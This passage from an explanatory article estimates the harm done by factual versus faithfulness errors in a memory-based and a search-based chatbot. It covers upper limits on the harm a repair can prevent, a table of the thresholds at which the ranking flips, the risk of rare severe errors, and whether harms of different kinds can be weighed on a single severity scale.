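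A developer choosing what to fix should still count the 36 units under both options. Eliminating every factual error would prevent up to 27 + 36 = 63 units, and eliminating every faithfulness error would prevent up to 72 + 36 = 108. The difference is still 45 units, but the ratio of faithfulness to factual errors falls from about 2.7 to 1.7.

These are upper limits, because a repair may make a claim true without making it faithful to the source, or the reverse.

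### Where the order flips

The next table shows where changing one figure at a time in the original example reverses which kind of error does more harm. It excludes errors that are both factual and faithfulness errors.

| Figure changed | Memory: faithfulness errors lead if it is | Search: factual errors lead if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors per 1,000 answers | below 9, instead of 50 | above 40, instead of 15 |
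| Faithfulness errors per 1,000 answers | above 56, instead of 10 | below 17, instead of 45 |
| Share of factual errors missed | below 0.11, instead of 0.6 | impossible |
| Share of faithfulness errors missed | impossible | below 0.30, instead of 0.8 |
| Severity of factual errors | below 0.53, instead of 3 | above 8, instead of 3 |
| Severity of faithfulness errors | above 11.25, instead of 2 | below 0.75, instead of 2 |

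"Impossible" means that the ranking would stay the same even if users missed every error of that kind. For the searching chatbot, factual errors would do more harm than faithfulness errors if users caught more than 70% of the faithfulness errors. Users are unlikely to catch that many when the sources are web links, which few people open, but a lawyer checking a summary against a contract might.

The formula also assumes that users miss severe and trivial errors equally often. Suppose there are ten errors, nine with a severity of 1 and one with a severity of 21, for an average of 3. If users miss six of them, the formula gives 6 × 3 = 18. The real harm is 26 if the severe error is among the six, and 6 if it isn't. Evaluators should therefore average the severity of only the missed errors when they can.

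Average severity is sensitive to rare, very harmful errors. Users of the searching chatbot miss nine factual errors per 1,000 answers, with an average severity of 3. If one of those had a severity of 60 instead of 3, the harm from factual errors would rise from 27 to 84 and exceed the 72 from faithfulness errors. A test of a few hundred answers could easily miss an error that rare.

### Can severity go on one scale?

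One may object that the severity figures are meaningless because the harms have no common unit and fall on different people. Moffatt lost money, Walters complained of damage to his reputation, and the London patient briefly worried that he had diabetes, while a wrong dose could kill someone. On this view, expressing such harms as a single number requires a moral judgment that readers can't see in the figure.

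The objection is right that severity is a matter of judgment, but the ranking doesn't require a precise value for each severity, because only the ratio between them affects the order. In the example, factual errors do more harm for the memory chatbot if they are, on average, at least about 0.27 times as severe as faithfulness errors. Faithfulness errors do more harm for the searching chatbot if factual errors are less than four times as severe. Two people who disagree about the ratio will still rank the errors the same way for each chatbot if both place it between 0.27 and 4.

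Evaluators can also compare harms without a common scale by counting injuries, financial losses and damaged reputations separately. If one kind of error causes more of each, it does more harm however the three are weighted. Grading errors by severity within each category, as translation evaluators do, would keep a trivial loss from counting as much as a ruinous one.

Neither approach settles the matter if, for instance, factual errors cause more injuries and faithfulness errors cause more financial loss. A developer with a limited budget still has to choose which to reduce first. Treating all errors as equal is also a judgment, since it gives a vomiting wife the same weight as a vomiting patient. It is better for the developer to publish its weights so that a hospital or a law firm can replace them with its own.
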